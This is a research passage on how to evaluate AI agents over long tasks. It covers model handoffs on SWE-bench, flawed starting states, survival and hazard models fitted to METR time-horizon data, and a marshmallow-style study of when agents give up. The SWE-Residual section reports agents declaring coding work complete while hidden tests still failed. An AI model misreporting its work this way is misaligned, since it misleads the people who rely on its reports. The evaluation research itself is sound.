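A prefix value describes one agent's chances from its own earlier work. To compare two agents, an evaluator can let both continue from the same prefix, and Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, come close to this. They paired a weaker and a stronger model from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol) and switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They made about 58,000 runs and compared only tasks on which the first model was still working at the switch. There were seven switch points, ranging from the step count by which 5% of the first model's runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended to the one by which half had, so the switch often came late. When the weaker model went first, it had on average already taken more than half as many steps as it needs for a whole task.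 The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven points:

| | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks on which the weaker model reached the switch** | | |
| Weaker model throughout | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Weaker starts, stronger finishes | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| The same, but the stronger model sees only the edited files | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| Stronger model throughout | 79.2 | 83.7 |
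| **Tasks on which the stronger model reached the switch** | | |
| Weaker model throughout | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger starts, weaker finishes | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| The same, but the weaker model sees only the edited files | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Stronger model throughout | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The stronger model's solve rate is 19 to 25 points higher when each model does the whole task, but only 5 to 10 points higher when both continue from the same kind of beginning with the full transcript. So the stronger models are better at the later part, but at least half of their overall advantage depends on which model did the work before the switch. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one model is always continuing its own work while the other is continuing another model's.

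The result also depends on what the second model sees. The stronger GPT model recovered 36% of the gap between the two models when it took over with the full transcript, and 84% when it saw only the edited files. After taking over, it averaged about 7 steps with the transcript and about 15 without it, nearly as many as the 17 it needs for a whole task. Without the transcript, it probably repeated much of the early work, which may explain the higher recovery. If so, that version of the experiment doesn't isolate the later stages.

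*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports a similar pattern on reasoning problems spread over several sessions. Weaker models generally did better when they inherited a stronger model's history, while stronger models tended to do worse with a history from a weaker one. In one of the exceptions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in physics with the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B than with its own, mainly where one of its own earlier sessions had been cut off.

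### Clean states and flawed ones

These results support the main objection to prepared starts, that the state an evaluator sets up is usually cleaner than the one an agent would have produced. Suppose two agents fill in a form equally well after a clean login, but the weaker one often reaches the form logged in to the wrong account. A prepared start will correctly show that they are equally good at filling in the form, but a city that used both agents for the whole task would get more botched applications from the weaker one.

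Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, measured how much a flawed state can matter. They collected the results of coding runs in which an agent had declared its work complete although hidden tests still failed. Five other agents then attempted the same tasks, once from the original code and once from the flawed work. They received only the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the results were:

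| | Solved from a clean start | Solved from flawed work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

The median flawed state already passed 98% of the tests. The agents usually accepted the state they were given. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, even though the agents could pass most of those tests from a clean start.

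The ranking also changed, with Qwen-3.8-Flash last from a clean start but second from flawed work. GPT-6-Sol, which came first, noticed the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, while Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did so in at most 2 of 30. A clean prepared start can't show this difference because it has no defect to repair.

The drop is probably larger than in an ordinary handover between stages, because Li and colleagues selected states that looked finished but weren't. An agent that starts at a later milestone knows there is more to do. The flawed work also came from other agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well each agent would cope with its own mistakes.

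Evaluators who want to predict how agents will perform in real use can instead have each agent continue from its own earlier work. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), every task is a chain of 5 to 15 large programming requests, and each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. The graders score every step, even if an earlier one failed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed all the steps in only 18.5% of its runs. This design measures how often agents fail at each step in realistic conditions, but it can't distinguish a weakness at step 6 from the effects of bad code written at step 2. Most of the graders also retest earlier features, so one uncorrected bug can cause several steps to fail.

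An evaluator can answer both questions by having each agent attempt a stage from states that both agents produced. Suppose that the failure rates are as follows:

| | From the weaker agent's states | From the stronger agent's states |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent fails | 40% | 25% |
| Stronger agent fails | 30% | 15% |

In normal use, each agent starts the stage from states its own earlier work produced, and the weaker agent fails 40% of the time while the stronger one fails 15%. When both start from the same states, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10, which reflects their difference in ability at this stage. The other 15 points come from differences in the states the agents produce earlier. A developer who trained the weaker agent only on this stage could hope to remove only the 10 points.

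This works only for tasks on which both agents sometimes reach the stage. If the weaker agent never reaches it, it produces no states to start from. The evaluator can still measure the weaker agent's ability from a clean state or from a state the stronger agent produced, but can't measure how it would do from its own states until someone improves its performance on the earlier stages.

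## Repeated runs and survival models

Prepared starts require evaluators to build special starting states, so most evidence on long tasks still comes from agents that start at the beginning. Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail, can provide more information about these runs than a success rate. Researchers have used it to study whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. This matters for comparing tiers because a stronger agent usually gets further, so if the risk changes along the way, it will face a different risk late in its runs than the weaker agent faced when it failed.

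### From time horizons to half-lives

The best-known data come from METR. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 software tasks that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. They then fitted a curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For o3, a model from 2025, h was 110 minutes. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR kept adding models to its plot until Claude Mythos in May 2026. But in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had already described an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

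Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a task would take a human, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole attempt to fail, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

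Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 25% (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The results for people fitted less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, where a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but twelve hours is eight times as long, and 50% to the eighth power is about 0.4%.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

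In January 2026, Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t / s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The estimate for people was 0.37. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time t doubles. Stronger models had lower hazards throughout, but k was not clearly related to their strength. Less than two weeks later, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because every model's k was below 1.

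The fits were weak evidence for a falling hazard, which would help on long tasks because an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted better for seven of the fourteen language models and the Weibull for the other seven, and warned that task length and task difficulty are almost the same thing in these data.

### What a second run of the same task adds

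METR's curve compares success rates across tasks of different lengths rather than following an agent through a single task. The success rate at 40 minutes comes from 40-minute tasks, and the rate at 80 minutes comes from other tasks that take 80 minutes. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the curve can look like a falling hazard even when no individual task has one. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

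Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks of each length are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 320 minutes:

| Task length | 20 min | 40 min | 80 min | 160 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on hard tasks | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Success on easy tasks | 96% | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| Success on all tasks | 73% | 58% | 45% | 36% |
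| Prediction from one constant hazard | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| Two runs of a task both succeed | 58% | 45% | 36% | 25% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 53% | 34% | 20% | 13% |

The success rate across all tasks declines much more slowly than a single constant hazard predicts, so a Weibull fit would give k below 1. This is the frailty effect from mortality statistics. Zhao simulated agents with constant hazards on tasks of varying difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave k = 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's estimates for real agents.

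Zhao then proved that, in a model where each task has its own difficulty and a Weibull hazard, METR's curve is compatible with any k of at least β. If β is below 1, the hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. β is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

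The last two rows of the table show how a second run helps distinguish the two explanations for the slow decline. If it came from a falling hazard on equally hard tasks, two runs of a 40-minute task would both succeed 34% of the time (58% squared). With constant hazards and tasks of unequal difficulty, both runs succeed 45% of the time, because the easy tasks tend to succeed twice. One run of an 80-minute task also succeeds 45% of the time, because under a constant hazard, running a task twice carries the same total risk as running one task of twice the length.

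Zhao's general rule follows from the same reasoning. Two runs always double the accumulated hazard. If the hazard accumulates as tᵏ, a single task must be 2^(1/k) times as long to double it, which is 2 times if k is 1 and 1.41 times if k is 2. The curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve shifted by 1/k on a log₂ scale of task length. To estimate k, an evaluator finds the length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs both do on a shorter task. For the equally hard tasks in the table, two runs both succeed 34% of the time at 40 minutes, and one run does at about 179 minutes. The second length is 4.5 times the first, a shift of 2.2, so k is about 0.46, which correctly indicates a falling hazard.

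Repeated runs in METR's data have the same outcome more often than the single-run curve predicts. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if success depended only on the agent and the human time, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So tasks of the same length must differ a good deal in difficulty, unless the runs of a task are correlated for some other reason, such as a shared fault in the equipment.

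They also found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for agents. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. If we read the plot of agents' success rate against human time as a survival curve, this flat stretch would mean that agents hardly ever fail between the second and the thirtieth minute of a task. More plausibly, these tasks happen to be similarly difficult.

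### Are the first steps the same in a longer task?

Reading k as a change in risk within a task also requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its 24-step tasks and 40% of its 48-step tasks. It may do equally well on the first 24 steps of both, so that 80% of the 48-step runs are still correct at step 24 and half of those fail later. But the longer task may also make it worse from the start, so that only 60% are still correct at step 24 and a third of those fail later. Both explanations fit the same final results. The first assumes that task length doesn't affect performance on the early steps. Zhao proved that final results can refute this assumption only in special cases, such as when longer tasks have a higher success rate. In other cases, testing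 it requires a record of whether each run was still correct at an intermediate point.

Zhao did this in four experiments with an arithmetic task. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and computes each value from the last: xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ. The short version of each problem consists of the first half of the long one, with the same numbers. Each experiment had 100 new problems, and the model attempted each version of each problem eight times. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when those were all it had to do, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. Accuracy on the shared steps dropped in the others too:

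| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Drop in the longer task, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 of 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Second, more random sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 of 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Second, recommended sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 of 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 of 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 of 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

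Zhao wrote down the main tests for all four experiments in advance but did not register them externally. In the third experiment, this comparison was part of a broader planned test.

Much of the drop came from the longer lists of coefficients. With Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 values caused a drop of 11.5 points, although it added just 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 made little further difference. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop, and asking for more values accounted for much of the rest.

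When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short task. Similarly, if an evaluator using a prepared start also shortens the instructions, the agent may do better on the later part of the task than it would with the full instructions.

The experiments also gave direct evidence of how the hazard changes within a run. If the second half of a task is no riskier than the first, a run should get all 48 steps right at least as often as two runs both get the first 24 right. In the first experiment it did so 49.5 percentage points less often, and it also did so less often in the other three. Risk therefore accumulated faster in the second half on at least some of the problems. This agrees with the running-sum experiments by Sinha and colleagues, where accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on even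 though no runs dropped out. Neither task involved tools or a changing environment, so the hazard might behave differently in ordinary agent work.

Violating the prefix assumption also affects estimates of k. When longer tasks make the early steps harder, success declines faster with task length than it would within any one run, so the estimate of k is too high. In the second experiment, estimating k from final results gave 7.45, while applying the same method to the steps within the 48-step runs gave 4.20.

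### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied the two-run method to both of METR's public data releases, the original 170 tasks and the enlarged set of 228. Across the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1, so the repeated runs don't support a falling hazard. For the strongest models, many intervals lay entirely above 1, which would indicate a rising one, but the number depends on which runs and tasks the analysis includes:

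| Analysis | Original set: models with k above 1 | Enlarged set: models with k above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with times measured on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row guards against faults shared by runs that METR launched together, which make runs agree more often and so raise the estimate of k. The last row leaves out tasks whose human times are only estimates. Without those tasks, the evidence of a rising hazard disappears for the enlarged set, and Zhao doesn't know why.

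Even the first row has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as demanding for agents from the first step. METR's data contain only final results, so they can't show which explanation is right.

The 2026 claim that agents become safer as they work has therefore lost its main support, but nobody has shown the opposite for realistic tasks. Hamilton's finding that k is similar for weaker and stronger models is also hard to interpret, because each estimate combines how the failure rate changes during a task with how much tasks vary in difficulty for that model. For the same reason, the lower k for people doesn't show that they correct their mistakes better.

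### Early and late reasons for giving up

METR's curves don't show how runs failed either. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) recorded when each run ended and the reason the agent gave. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. They varied the agent's persona (such as a child or a senior), how much it craved the sweet, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. Eight older models made 84,540 runs, and about one in six ended early.

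A language model sorted the agents' last thoughts into seven kinds of reasons for giving up, and it agreed well with human annotators on a sample (kappa 0.83). Among agents that gave up in the first six steps, 43% cited an impulse or craving. Among those that gave up in the last six, 16% did, while 42% weighed costs and benefits and 20% cited fatigue or boredom.

Impulsive reasons may be less common in later failures because the more impulsive agents have already quit, rather than because agents become less impulsive and more calculating as they wait. Agents with a child persona gave impulsive reasons in 54% of their failures, compared with 19% for agents with a senior persona, and were especially prone to giving up in the first few steps. Late failures would then include fewer agents with a child persona, which would lower the share of impulsive reasons even if no agent's reasoning changed.

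But departing children can't be the whole explanation. Seniors had the lowest impulsive share of any age group, at 19%. If the reasons within each group had stayed the same, the overall share couldn't have fallen below 19%, whatever the mix of personas. The observed share was slightly lower, at 16%.

But the mix of models also changes. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite produced a third of all the labelled failures. Most of these came early, and impulse was the most common reason, while Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second wave of failures near the end, with fatigue a more frequent reason. Personas and models together could account for much more of the shift than personas alone.

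Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression like Mare's, with the 20 steps in place of school transitions. Each step has its own baseline risk, but the effects of the experimental conditions and the model are the same at every step. The odds that an agent still waiting gives up are an estimated 8.65 times as high with a child persona as with an adult one. The regression accounts for which agents are still waiting, but only as far as the recorded conditions capture this. It also combines all reasons for giving up and assumes that risk rises and falls in the same pattern for every model, which the researchers' own survival curves contradict. They tabulated the reasons separately, without adjusting for persona or model, so their analysis can't separate a change in the agents from a change in which agents were left.

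They acknowledge elsewhere that dropout changes which agents remain. The average number of early quitters that waiting agents had seen sometimes fell over time, because agents who saw many others give up were more likely to give up themselves. For the shift in reasons, they suggest instead that models may imitate how people talk about self-control, or that the task supplies different reasons at different times. For example, an agent at the first step has not yet had a long wait to complain about.

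The data could also be used to compare reasons within each of the 512 combinations of model and conditions, which had about 165 runs each. Within one combination, agents that couldn't see each other all started from the same prompt, so those that left early were no more impulsive at the outset than the rest. If the reasons still shifted within such groups, the cause would have to be something that happened during the runs, including what each agent had already written. The comparison would be too imprecise for combinations with few failures, such as those using GPT-4o-mini, which gave only 15 labelled reasons in the whole study.

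Even a clear result would have limited relevance to failures at work, for two reasons. The rules allowed the agents to take the smaller reward, so giving up was a poor choice rather than an inability to do the task. Also, the reason an agent writes down may not be what caused its decision.

### What a regression by stage would need

A similar regression could compare weaker and stronger agents at each stage of real tasks:

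log(hₐᵢₖ / (1 − hₐᵢₖ)) = αₖ + βₐₖ + uᵢ

Here hₐᵢₖ is the chance that agent a fails at stage k of task i after reaching it, αₖ is the stage's general difficulty, and uᵢ is the task's difficulty. The quantity of interest is βₐₖ, which measures how prone agent a is to failing at stage k. If two agents have the same β at stage 3, they are equally good at it on tasks of equal difficulty, even if one reaches it far more often.

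To estimate the model, researchers need a record of the stages each run reached. METR repeated its runs but published only their final results, so Zhao needed the prefix assumption. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at one or more fixed checkpoints, and include some tasks in both a short and a long version. If the tasks have different numbers of stages, the regression should also include a term for length, because the same step can be harder in a longer task.

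Repeated runs are needed to tell whether a failure was bad luck or a sign of a hard task. They also show whether a task is hard for every agent or only for some. The formula assumes that each task is equally hard for both agents, apart from their general strengths and weaknesses at each stage. Nguyen and Fithian found this too simple for METR's tasks, so their model allows for extra similarity among one agent's runs of the same task. It gives the tenth run of a task less weight than the first because the later run adds less information, so beyond a certain point, adding tasks is more useful than repeating them.

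The hardest requirement to meet is having enough late-stage runs by the weaker agent. Suppose it reaches the last stage in 5% of its runs and fails in 20% of those. To measure that failure rate to within about 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 60 runs that reach the last stage, which means starting about 1,200. Many of the 60 would probably come from the same few easy tasks, making the estimate less precise. On tasks where the weaker agent never reaches the last stage, the regression can only extrapolate from tasks where it does. Evaluators could check the extrapolation by using prepared starts on some of these tasks.

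Part of this data already exists for coding agents. The 60,000 repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified collected for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* have no stage labels, but the program used in *Coherence Collapse* could assign the failed runs to stages. That would show how often the same agent fails at different stages when it repeats the same bug, and whether stronger and weaker agents still differ in how often they fail at the fix after accounting for each bug's difficulty.
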